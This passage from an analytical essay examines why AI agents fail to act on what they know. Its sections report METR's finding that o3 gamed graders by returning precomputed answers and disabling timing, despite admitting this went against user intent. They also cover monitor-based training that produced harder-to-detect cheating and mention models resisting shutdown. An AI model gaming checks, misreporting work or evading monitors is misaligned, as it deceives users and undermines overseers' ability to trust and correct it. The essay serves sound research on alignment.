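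A high bill could mean that the agent misread the symptoms or that it read them and ordered badly. Earlier benchmarks couldn't tell these apart. RetailBench, a simulated shop that *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) lists with STOCKTAKE among studies of where diagnosis and action diverge, compares agents with a policy that sees facts they can't see. Deb and Krishnan instead built a reference program that sees only what the agent sees. It updates its probabilities by Bayes's rule, samples about 200 possible futures, and takes the action that is cheapest on average. At the other extreme they used a fixed rule that tops up the stock each week and ignores every symptom. An agent's skill is its position between the two:

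skill = (cost of fixed rule − cost of agent) ÷ (cost of fixed rule − cost of reference)

In one episode the fixed rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Its skill was 562 ÷ 2,169, or 0.26. The results over fifty episodes were:

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill | Episodes cheaper than the fixed rule | Correctly diagnosed weeks in which stock ran out |
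|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 | 26% |

The models identified the problems about equally often, and usually in the week the problems began, but the costs they incurred differed greatly. Two of the models did worse on average than a rule that uses no observations. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in getting from a correct diagnosis to the action it calls for.

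The last column is a poor measure of that gap. For every model, stock ran out more often in the bad weeks it had diagnosed than in the ones it had missed, because the worst weeks are both the easiest to notice and the hardest to get through without running out. The column also doesn't show the opposite error, in which an agent keeps the shelves full by spending more on protection than the lost sales would have cost. This seems to be why the two weakest models did so badly.

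In one episode, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised at once that a port had become congested and cut back its sea orders. Weeks later, with nothing in stock, it wrote "I already have a very large pipeline" and ordered nothing. The 104 units it was counting on were held up by the congestion it had recognised. It had both facts but did not combine them, much as David Lewis had three beliefs about the streets of Princeton that he had never put together. It ended the episode with four weeks of empty shelves, each week costing $660 to $823. When a canal closed for two weeks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in stock and ordered 80 more units, although it sold about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way.

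To order well, the agent needs to identify the congestion and also judge how bad it is and how long it will last. The reference program had the exact probabilities for this, while the models had only a verbal description. Some of the models' apparent control errors may therefore be forecasting errors.

The measure of perception is also lenient because it rewards an agent for naming a real problem but doesn't penalize false alarms. An agent that constantly reported problems would score well on detection, name problems quickly, and waste money on precautions. DeepSeek and Grok were the fastest to name problems and had the highest costs, so false alarms may explain part of their results. False alarms explain less of Claude's results. In the nine episodes where Claude did worse than the fixed rule, about nine in ten of its air shipments coincided with a real disruption, but it bought too many.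 Each model also played each episode only once, so the averages are more reliable than the individual cases.

### Agents that can see the future

If agents fail because they forecast badly, perfect forecasts should help them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They ran nine models that can process images on games and simulated physical tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Before making a real move, an agent could try it in an exact copy of the environment and see the result.

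Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5's success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%. GPT-5 used the simulator in about a fifth of its games, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its success rate dropped from 35% to 27%. When the researchers made simulation compulsory, results got worse still.

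Qian and colleagues used another language model to help classify the failures. Agents got stuck in loops, kept revising their plans, or misread the simulator's output. They also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess, when trying several moves and comparing the results would have been more useful.

Part of the loss may come from the rules of the experiment. In the published procedure, a simulated move uses up one of the agent's limited steps, just as a real move does. An agent that simulates every move therefore has fewer steps left to reach the goal, so declining to simulate can be sensible. But this doesn't explain cases where an agent uses a step to get a correct prediction and then misreads it.

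The researchers also asked the models questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and accuracy barely changed for any model. This simulator could be wrong, so ignoring it was less clearly a mistake, but a better video generator also made almost no difference.

### Writing the conclusion down first

Several groups have tried to get agents to act on what they know by making them state it first. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* applies this approach to reasoning about other people. Its benchmark, ToMA, tests whether models that correctly infer what someone believes or wants then act accordingly, in both cooperative and competitive situations. For instance, a model might infer that its opponent thinks a box is empty, but still guard the box as if the opponent were about to open it. The paper finds that good inferences do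 not guarantee good strategy, and proposes making the model explicitly analyse the other person's state of mind before it decides.

*PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to small models that answer questions about scientific papers. Such a model may recognise that the answer is probably in another section and then repeat the same search. *PaperGuide* trained models to draft a plan and then follow it, which resembles the if-then plans that help people collect their coupons. On a score that combines accuracy with the number of steps, models with 3 billion parameters improved by 5.5% and those with 7 billion by 3.2%, mostly by wasting fewer steps.

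Okcu and colleagues' experiment suggests why this can work, since one added sentence often redirected the agent's move. But a written conclusion influences the agent just as strongly when it is wrong. When Cheng and colleagues asked their models whether a tool was necessary, the models mostly acted on their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered that it didn't need a tool for any of the 817 factual questions, and then never searched. Without being asked, it had used the search engine on 98 of the 228 questions where it needed one.

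## AI systems that know what is wanted and pursue something else

The language model that walked into walls in Okcu and colleagues' maze gained nothing by it, but other AI systems do gain by acting against what they know. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, describes an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It asked o3, a model from OpenAI, to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer the grading software had already computed and returned it. The program also switched off the step that let the grader measure the running time, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

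An obvious explanation is that o3 knew what the user wanted but chose actions that would get a high score. Philosophers and AI researchers had argued for years that a system could fully understand its makers' wishes without being motivated by them.

### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) contains the best-known statement of the idea behind this argument, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi forever.

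Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can search for the best plan in the same way whatever its goal is. The expected value rule also separates skill from goals, since an agent can improve its probabilities without changing its utilities.

Bostrom qualifies the thesis by noting that a very simple system may not have the memory for complicated goals, and that an intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. A set of goals may also have to be connected to a system's decisions before we can say that the system has them. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals AI companies will produce. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version that is closer to this practical question. It argues that if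 people can build AI with human-level intelligence, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone would support Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral truths move everyone who fully understands them, a system could have other desires strong enough to prevail, or it could be superb at planning but unable to understand those truths. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will occur on a Tuesday. This man would rather face agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be an excellent planner.

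Bostrom's conclusion follows to some extent from his definition of intelligence as skill at planning, and someone who thinks intelligence includes seeing what is worth wanting could object to that. But skill at planning is what lets a system change the world, so this is the right definition for anyone worried about what such systems will do.

### Knowing without caring

The argument from this thesis to a knowing-doing gap in AI needs several more premises:

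1. A capable system will learn what its makers want, because their wishes are facts about the world and help it to predict what they will do.
2. Learning such a fact changes the system's world model. It changes what the system does only if the system already values something that the fact bears on.
3. Training rewards behaviour, and different values can produce the same behaviour in training. A system that wants to help and a system that wants high scores will both do well wherever helping earns a high score.
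4. So a system can come out of training with values its makers didn't intend, and know perfectly well what they did intend.
5. Greater intelligence won't put this right, because it makes the system better at pursuing the values it has.

Bostrom gives a further reason for the last step. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone, including itself, from changing them. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts the goal of keeping its promises because nobody would trade with it otherwise.

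Suppose a system can either attempt a programming task honestly, with a 40% chance of passing the tests, or cheat, with a 90% chance. It assigns a value of 10 to passing and no value to anything else.

EV(honest attempt) = 0.4 × 10 = 4

EV(cheat) = 0.9 × 10 = 9

The user gains 10 from a program that works and loses 5 by relying on a fake that passes. By the user's values, the honest attempt is worth 4 and the cheat is worth 0.9 × (−5) = −4.5. If the system becomes certain of both of these values, its world model improves, but it still values the honest attempt at 4 and the cheat at 9.

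The system might also have a slight aversion to cheating. If its own values count against cheating by an amount c, it will still cheat unless c is greater than 5. A system that "doesn't care" what its makers want may therefore care somewhat but have a stronger motive to do something else, just as Leontius was disgusted by the thought of looking at the corpses but had a stronger desire to look.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. If trainers reward a system for doing what people want in enough different situations, they put pressure on bad preferences as well as false beliefs, but they can reward or penalise only what they notice. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of a bridge finds out when it falls, whether or not anyone is checking the work. A system that pursues high scores gets no such correction as long as the actions that score well are also helpful. When they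 aren't, the system is corrected only if somebody notices.

### The dispute over GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could answer everyday moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Later that year, Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* claimed this was evidence against some of what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had long said. MIRI is a research group known for its pessimism about alignment, the task of getting AI to act as its makers intend.

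MIRI's writers often told stories about wishes that go wrong. In one by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a person wishes for their mother to be far from the middle of a burning building, but doesn't specify that she should be alive. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because Mickey instructed it only to fill the cauldron, and called this "pretty realistic" as fiction about AI goes. Many people took such stories to mean that a machine would never grasp common sense, and when GPT-4 did, they told MIRI to reconsider its views.

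Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger answered that getting an AI to know human values was never the hard part. Soares recalled people saying that of course an AI could learn what it needed to about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans. They had expected the difficulty to be making it care. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes compares this to contraception. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they haven't concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent.

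Barnett accepts all this and says that his claim was a different one. On his reading, MIRI described two problems:

- writing down a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would
- getting an AI to maximise that function.

Barnett thinks GPT-4 is real progress on the first. A system that privately understands human values might lie or stay silent about them, whereas anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get a reasonable answer. He quotes Soares writing in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task", and argues that if the task has turned out to be fairly easy, MIRI should be somewhat more optimistic.

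He seems right that MIRI presented both problems as hard and that the first has become easier. How much this helps depends on what one can do with the function. A powerful system trying to get high ratings from GPT-4 can bring about good outcomes or make bad ones look good to GPT-4, and the ratings alone give it no reason to prefer the good outcomes. o3 bypassed a grader that could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

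A year later, Barnett said more simply that people had feared AI that would follow a flawed goal literally, whereas language models mostly do what users mean. "Mostly" is fair, but o3's program is a good example of what people had feared. The grader checked for a correct answer in a short time, and o3 supplied exactly that, even though, unlike Mickey's broom, it knew what was wanted.

### Where a system's wants come from

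The AI researcher Steven Byrnes defends the second premise with an account of how brains work. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he imagines seeing a man called Ahmed stand in a queue and come away with ice cream. We learn what Ahmed wants, and what would happen if we stood there too. We learn just as much whether or not we like ice cream, but we have a reason to join him only if we do.

Most people also have some desire to act as others do. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which make fitting in rewarding for its own sake. Someone without these instincts could understand Ahmed just as well without caring about him, as a hunter understands his prey. Byrnes thinks this is why attempts to teach psychopaths to care about others have sometimes only made them better at pretending to care.

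On this account, a world model affects behaviour only through another system, which learns from reward what to pursue. In people, the reward comes mainly from the hypothalamus and the brainstem, which make food feel good when we are hungry and make pain feel bad. Byrnes expects future AI to have the same basic design. Its programmers would have to write the reward function, and he says nobody yet knows how to write one that makes kindness rewarding in itself. He expects a system without such a function to treat people like any other complicated machinery it can use.

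He doesn't think this describes today's language models very well, because what they observe can shape their behaviour without their wanting anything. In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and when people use it, the prediction becomes its output. If people in the training text usually answer politely, the model does too, without needing any desire to imitate them.

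Later stages of training do use reward. To show how little he thinks they add, Byrnes makes up some figures for the chance that a model proves a difficult theorem:

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After training on people's or AI systems' ratings | 1% |
| After training on problems a computer can check | 30% |

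Learning from text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten between the first row and the last. But the later stages still make one kind of output 300 times more common, so they could matter a lot for honesty. If a model that has only learned from text would cheat on one task in a thousand, and cheating worked, the same amount of later-stage training could make it cheat on nearly a third of tasks.

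Byrnes also worries that training on checkable problems rewards whatever gets the result, and he cites reports from users that the newer "reasoning" models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that AI can do impressive things in only two ways, by copying skilled people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. Searching tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", and he thinks AI will need it to go far beyond what people already know.

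A reader of that post objected that a system might start by imitating people and keep roughly human goals as it learned to plan for itself. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box, making discoveries. Something has to decide which new ideas they keep, and he thinks the influence of the original human text would fade as those decisions accumulated. He may be right, but this is a guess about systems nobody has built. His distinction between the two sources of behaviour is more useful for present models, since it suggests looking for problems where they have had the most training by reward.

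### The chatbot that gives good advice and ignores it

Yudkowsky and Soares think that ordinary chatbots already know better than to encourage delusions, but don't care. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects reports of people who developed delusions over long conversations with a chatbot. Some came to believe that they and the chatbot had a mission to save the world, and others that the chatbot was a god or was in love with them. Yet ChatGPT and Claude answer no when asked whether a chatbot should encourage such beliefs, and they can explain how to avoid doing so.

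The reports show a gap between what chatbots profess and what they do, but the gap has more than one possible explanation. The question about psychosis is general and names the condition, whereas the conversation consists of hundreds of messages from one person whose ideas gradually get stranger, and nobody says that he is ill. Aristotle would say that the chatbot knows the rule but doesn't recognize that this case falls under it. Training that rewards answers people like could also have taught the chatbot to agree with them, which would be closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

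Models also differ in how they respond to delusional users. 404 Media, a technology news site, reports on a study in which Grok and Gemini did worst and Claude and the newest GPT model were safest. So developers can narrow this particular gap, but we can't tell from this result whether they did it by making their models better at recognising delusions or less inclined to please.

On another page of the site, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write code with security flaws, and the models also began to declare themselves Nazis. If training a model in one bad behaviour produces others, training it in one good behaviour might produce other good ones. They accept this as a minor reason for optimism. But they doubt that whatever the models represent as "good" matches what people would want on reflection, and they don't think that having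 a concept of goodness means being driven by it. They compare a model's changing characters to masks, and say the machinery that picks the mask is what matters.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that a system can know what honesty is and be unmoved by it, but he thinks this is less likely for systems that learned the concept early. Natural selection couldn't have given our ancestors a desire to spread their genes as such, because they had no concept of a gene. People's use of contraception is therefore a poor guide to how AI will behave. Language models have concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness before anyone starts to shape their conduct, so training can use them.

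He also points out that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over, though imperfectly, to situations outside the training. He says pessimists who treat every alarming chatbot as evidence should also count the ordinary, well-behaved ones. To him, models that have deceived people or resisted being shut down mostly seem to have been trying to be helpful or harmless, play a recognisable character, or finish the task, rather than pursuing alien goals, though he adds that some may have come to want power or survival for its own sake.

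This is some reassurance about the systems' goals, but much less about whether those goals match their users'. A system that will do anything to finish the task has a familiar goal, and o3 seems to have had that goal. Carlsmith's larger hope is that a system can be safe without having exactly the right values. It needs a strong enough aversion to certain actions, such as resisting correction or seizing power, and it could have that aversion along with many odd desires. In the programming example, a developer who can't remove the system's interest in passing the tests might still be able to raise c above 5. Carlsmith thinks this approach might work for systems of moderate ability, but that relying on it would be extremely dangerous for systems that have strange motives and are smarter than people.

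### Models that cheat and admit it

METR's tests of o3 give the most direct evidence on whether a model can knowingly do something unwanted. METR found such cheating, which it calls reward hacking, in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high, or at least 30% of runs, on a second set that includes AI research tasks. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated every time. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the second set because it could read the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier, or because the tasks were harder.

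People who tried METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. They could also cheat more simply, such as by starting the clock late, and a few did.

o3's answers to the question about the user's intention came after it had made the plan, so they don't prove that it had the user's wishes in view while planning. The model in the maze also gave the right answer about the wall when someone asked. METR therefore tried putting the user's wishes in front of o3 beforehand. On one task, it added a sentence telling o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. It ran each version 20 times and checked whether o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. The added sentences made almost no difference, and most runs still contained one. When the instructions said that the work would help scientists with research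 that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 runs out of 20.

Twenty runs are too few to detect a modest effect, since a drop from 16 cheating runs to 12 could easily be chance. But they are enough to show that a plain request didn't stop the cheating. It is hard to argue that the user's wishes never came to mind in these runs, the way a forecast might slip someone's mind as they leave the house.

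OpenAI also ran a METR classifier over a sample of METR's past queries to o3 and shared o3's private reasoning from the cases most likely to involve cheating. In the cases METR confirmed as cheating, the reasoning described the same tricks as o3's visible output, so o3 had worked out the tricks before using them.

### Other explanations of the cheating

METR concludes that o3 understands what users want and seems "misaligned with the user's goals". Details in METR's report also suggest several other explanations, which apply to different parts of the evidence.

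In some cases, o3 may have been wrong about what was allowed. On some tasks, it consistently said that its tricks were in line with the user's intention. METR also raises the possibility that a model might treat a test as a game in which finding loopholes is part of the challenge, especially in cybersecurity, where the task is often to break in. A model that really believes this is mistaken about what the user wants, so it has no knowing-doing gap. A model that has just read an instruction not to cheat is less likely to believe it.

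Other cases may be failures of ability. One of METR's tasks allows only a few basic operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR left these runs out of its count because it couldn't tell whether a model was cheating or had forgotten the rule. Forgetting it would be a case of goal neglect. In another task, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted that as reward hacking because o3 had probably picked up the habit by cheating successfully in training. If so, the behavior resembles the lever-pressing of Adams's rats more than a considered decision to deceive.

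Ability affects deliberate cheating too. In the programming example, the system cheats unless its aversion to cheating exceeds 10 × (0.9 − p), where p is the chance that an honest attempt passes.

| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Aversion needed to prevent cheating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 |
| 40% | 5 |
| 85% | 0.5 |

A system with an aversion of 3 would cheat on the first two tasks and do the third honestly, even though its values are the same throughout. We therefore can't infer a model's values from how often it cheats, and a new model that cheats less may only be better at the work.

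METR raises conflicting training as another possible explanation. Developers train a model to get the highest score on some tasks and to respect what people ask for on others. METR's tests probably look more like the first kind. The model may have learned one pattern of behaviour for scored problems and another for questions about right and wrong, without learning which matters more. METR's question about the user's intention moved o3 from the first kind of situation to the second, so its ten answers of "no" may show only that it had learned the second pattern.

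The persona explanation of the cheating is similar, except that the patterns belong to characters the model can play, such as a conscientious assistant and a ruthless competitor. Carlsmith accepts that models switch characters, as do Yudkowsky and Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they draw different conclusions. Carlsmith finds it reassuring when people can recognise the character, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the switching shows that a model's fine words are weak evidence of what drives it.

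If behaviour depends on which pattern or character a situation brings out, small changes in wording should affect it a good deal. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* reports that the amount of cheating was highly sensitive to the prompt in four scenarios given to OpenAI and Anthropic models. METR found that instructions hardly mattered, but it tested them on only one model and one task. Sensitivity to wording is also compatible with stable values, because a change of wording can alter what a model expects to happen. A person who often parks illegally, but never outside a police station, has the same attitude to parking in both places.

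These explanations are more compatible with the one from values than they seem. If conflicting training has left a model pursuing high scores whenever it sees a scoring program, then it values high scores in those situations, but it lacks a single set of values for every situation. This doesn't help the user with a fake program, but it may make the problem easier to fix, since a developer could try to extend the model's good behaviour to more kinds of task.

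METR warns against the most obvious remedy, which is to have a second model watch for cheating and penalise whatever it finds. It cites work by OpenAI in which this kind of training sometimes led models to cheat in ways that were harder for the monitor to detect. Training can have this effect even on a model that doesn't know what the monitor is looking for, because if the monitor catches only the clumsy attempts, the subtle ones go unpunished and become more common. So although the models appear to use what they know to avoid being caught, the result doesn't by itself refute the view that they simply fail to connect what they know with what they do.

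## How to tell a failure of integration from a difference in values

METR's record of o3's cheating is compatible with the model wanting high scores, misunderstanding the task, or repeating a habit from training. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to investigate such cases, argues that worrying behaviour in general doesn't establish that a model has bad aims, because confusion can lead to the same action. Watching for longer wouldn't settle the question by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of what an agent would do in every situation is compatible with any values.

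### Why behaviour fits too many explanations

They divide a person into a reward and a planner. The reward, R, is a function that gives a number for how good each action is in each situation, so it represents the person's values. The planner, p, is whatever turns those values into conduct, including the person's skill, biases and lapses of memory. The result is a policy, π, which is a full list of what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward fit the person if together they produce the right policy:

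p(R) = π

Some planner fits any reward you care to name, because one possible planner ignores the reward and produces π regardless.

Suppose someone takes an umbrella if it is already raining when they open the front door. If it is dry, they leave the umbrella behind, whether the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain or a 5% chance. At least five kinds of person would do this:

| Kind of person | Planner | Reward |
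|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | Does what is best, judging only by the view from the door | Carrying −1, getting wet −10 |
| Umbrella-hater | Does what is best, using the forecast too | Carrying −8, getting wet −10 |
| Perverse | Does what is worst, using the forecast too | Carrying +8, getting wet +10 |
| Creature of routine | Takes it in rain and leaves it otherwise, whatever the reward | Nothing matters |
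| Self-approver | Does what is best | 1 for whatever this person does, 0 for anything else |

The forgetful person shows a failure of integration, while the umbrella-hater has different values, so leaving the umbrella is the better choice for them even at a 70% chance of rain. The perverse person loves carrying umbrellas, loves getting wet even more, and always picks whichever they like less. In the rain they could gain 10 by getting soaked, but they carry the umbrella and gain 8.

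The perverse person is the umbrella-hater with both parts reversed, and the same trick works on any pair. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as if it were its opposite. Then:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Further observations can rule out particular pairs. On a dry morning with a 90% forecast, the umbrella-hater should take the umbrella, since leaving it has an expected loss of 9, while the forgetful person should still leave it. But if the person does leave it, someone who favours the explanation from values can raise the disutility of carrying it to 9.5, and that explanation will fit the observations again.

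When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. By that measure the creature of routine and the self-approver are very simple, because they add almost nothing to a list of what the person does. The perverse person is about as simple as the umbrella-hater, since reversing both parts takes only a few extra characters. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

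This part of the result is less firm than the first. It assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one that abbreviates the right pair to a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, rather than prove, that the right pair must be complicated, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Even if a simple theory explained such details, it would make its own reversal simpler too, so simplicity still wouldn't rule out the perverse person.

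People nevertheless judge each other's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. Their term for these is "normative assumptions". The assumption that people usually try to get what they want is enough to rule out the perverse person. It is harder to choose between forgetfulness and a dislike of umbrellas, because both are ordinary.

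Economists face the same problem when they estimate what people want from what they do. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of their methods, Rawat and Rust (2026) give an example with three situations and two possible actions. Behaviour provides only 3 numbers from which to estimate 22 unknowns, which are the discount factor, rewards and beliefs. Researchers therefore have to assume some of them. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so researchers can use the direction of each serve to infer what the player believes about the odds. If they instead assume that people's beliefs are accurate, they can work towards what people want. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can fit past behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Neither assumption is safe in the umbrella case, because the beliefs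 and the values are both in doubt.

If two explanations predict exactly the same record, extending the record doesn't help tell them apart. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) lists reliable statements from the person, interventions, and justified assumptions as things that can. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a case where intervening works. A user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail. Suppose one option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user then perceives it succeeding 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time, and acts exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds that often.

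An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user this is. If the observer makes an option fail every time, an unbiased user will give it up, but a user with confirmation bias may carry on, because they discount failures more the more they trust an option. Biechy and colleagues prove that this intervention can reveal confirmation bias, but it doesn't reveal every bias. A user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure will react to the forced failures as an unbiased user would.

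### Tests that change the situation

Suppose Nora and Tom both leave their umbrellas at home when the forecast is 70%, and both say that carrying one is no trouble. Nora is telling the truth, but she doesn't think of the forecast as she leaves. Tom does think of it, but carrying an umbrella has a disutility of 8 for him.

| Test | Nora (failed integration) | Tom (different values) |
|---|---|---|
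| Put a card with the forecast on the door | Takes the umbrella | Leaves it |
| Have them wear a suit that rain would ruin | Leaves it, unless the suit makes her think of rain | Takes it |
| Sell them a reminder, or a fine for leaving it behind | Buys the reminder | Buys neither |
| See whether they use the forecast when hanging out washing | May forget it there too | Uses it |
| Ask them to carry an umbrella for a friend on a dry day | Doesn't mind | Minds |
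| Go through the calculation with them | Takes the umbrella | Accepts the sums but says that carrying costs him more |

A reminder is informative only if it brings the fact to mind without adding a reason to act on it. If Tom's wife tells him pointedly that it will rain, and ignoring her would be worse for him by more than 1, he will take the umbrella too. She may also make him think that rain is more likely. A card that shows only the forecast avoids the first problem and partly avoids the second.

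A failed reminder doesn't prove a difference in values either. In Duncan's experiments, the plus or minus sign was a reminder, and people who understood it still ignored it. Someone can also read the card and walk out by habit. Likewise, o3 planned to cheat after METR told it not to, but that doesn't rule out every failure of integration.

Higher stakes ought to affect Tom more. If the suit raises his loss from getting wet to 30, he would lose 21 on average by leaving the umbrella, so he takes it. The suit shouldn't change what Nora does if she isn't thinking about rain, but people in expensive clothes tend to think about rain. So someone who becomes more careful when the stakes rise may always have cared and only now be paying attention.

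It can even be sensible to pay attention only when the stakes are high. Suppose recalling the forecast each morning takes Nora 1 unit of effort, and rain is likely on one morning in ten. On such a morning, remembering spares her trouble equal to 6 units, or 0.6 a day on average, which is less than the effort it takes. If she wears the suit every day, remembering spares her 20 units on such a morning, or 2 a day, which is worth the effort. Her forgetfulness would then be a reasonable way to pursue her own values with limited attention. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss attempts to explain biases in this way, and think they would be extremely difficult to carry out in practice.

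An experimenter could partly separate attention from values by varying the card and the suit independently. Tom should respond to the suit with or without the card, and should ignore the card when he is in ordinary clothes. Nora should take the umbrella whenever the card is up, whatever she is wearing.

Offering people ways to restrain themselves can reveal values that change over time. Someone whose dislike of umbrellas grows as he reaches for one might pay to be subject to the fine, much as the rickshaw drivers gave up money for a reason to stay sober. But the fine also makes the umbrella easier to remember, so Nora might pay for it too. And people who don't foresee that their values will change won't pay for it, even though they need it.

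Behaviour that looks like an effort at self-restraint can also have another cause. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a woman called Beth who takes a long route to a vegetarian café instead of a shorter one past a doughnut shop. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on the longer route, not knowing that it was closed.

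Testing people in a new setting can mislead because both knowledge and values can depend on the setting. Nora may remember the forecast when she hangs out the washing and still forget it at the door, much as Egan's friend forgot about the power cut on the way upstairs. Remembering it at the washing line shows that she has the information, but not that it was available to her at the door. Tom may happily carry a friend's umbrella because he dislikes looking overcautious only on his own account.

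Researchers also study AI models by changing the setting. *Why did my model do that?* reports that the language model Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 65% of runs when a file it read contained evidence of surveillance, and never did when researchers replaced that content with something mundane. This establishes that the evidence triggered the behaviour, but not whether the model cares about surveillance or has learned to treat such a file as a cue to report. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that behaviour may not reveal an agent's aims if the agent acts differently when it recognises a test.

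Supplying a missing step of reasoning should help someone who knows the facts but hasn't worked out what follows from them. But an argument can also change people's minds without revealing anything they already wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a puzzle involving risky choices, then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds and contradicted their earlier view of what was rational. They may have seen something they had missed, or just found the argument hard to resist.

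One precaution is to give similar people an equally good argument for the other side. If they change their minds too, the argument is probably doing more than helping people connect what they already know. Language models need the same check. Okcu and colleagues could often redirect their maze agent with a single sentence endorsing its second choice, so a correct hint that works is weak evidence of an integration failure unless an incorrect hint fails.

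*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a test that doesn't depend on what the agent values. Suppose Nora says on 100 mornings that the chance of rain is 70%, and it rains on 70 of those days. If she acts on the belief she states, she should take her umbrella equally often on wet days and dry ones. If she takes it on 42 of the 70 wet days but only 6 of the 30 dry ones, she must be using information she didn't state, such as the colour of the sky. No fixed set of values could explain the difference. The test can't detect information that people state but don't use, because someone who never takes an umbrella would pass it.

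### Looking at how the agent decides

We could avoid some of this guesswork if we could see how an agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, so the hand ends and the better cards win the money. Perhaps she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he has the better hand. These two sets of values are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

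If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether the program calculated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when that chance was high or low. But we would have to know which part of the program represented that chance, and the parts of brains and neural networks aren't labelled. In an experiment reported by Anthropic, AI systems judged whether a particular change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Systems with tools for reading that model's internal activity did no better than a system that saw only the transcript.

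### Inferring values from biased choices

Evans and colleagues tried to infer a person's values, beliefs and biases all at once. Their program considers many possible people, works out how likely each would be to make the observed choices, and applies Bayes's rule:

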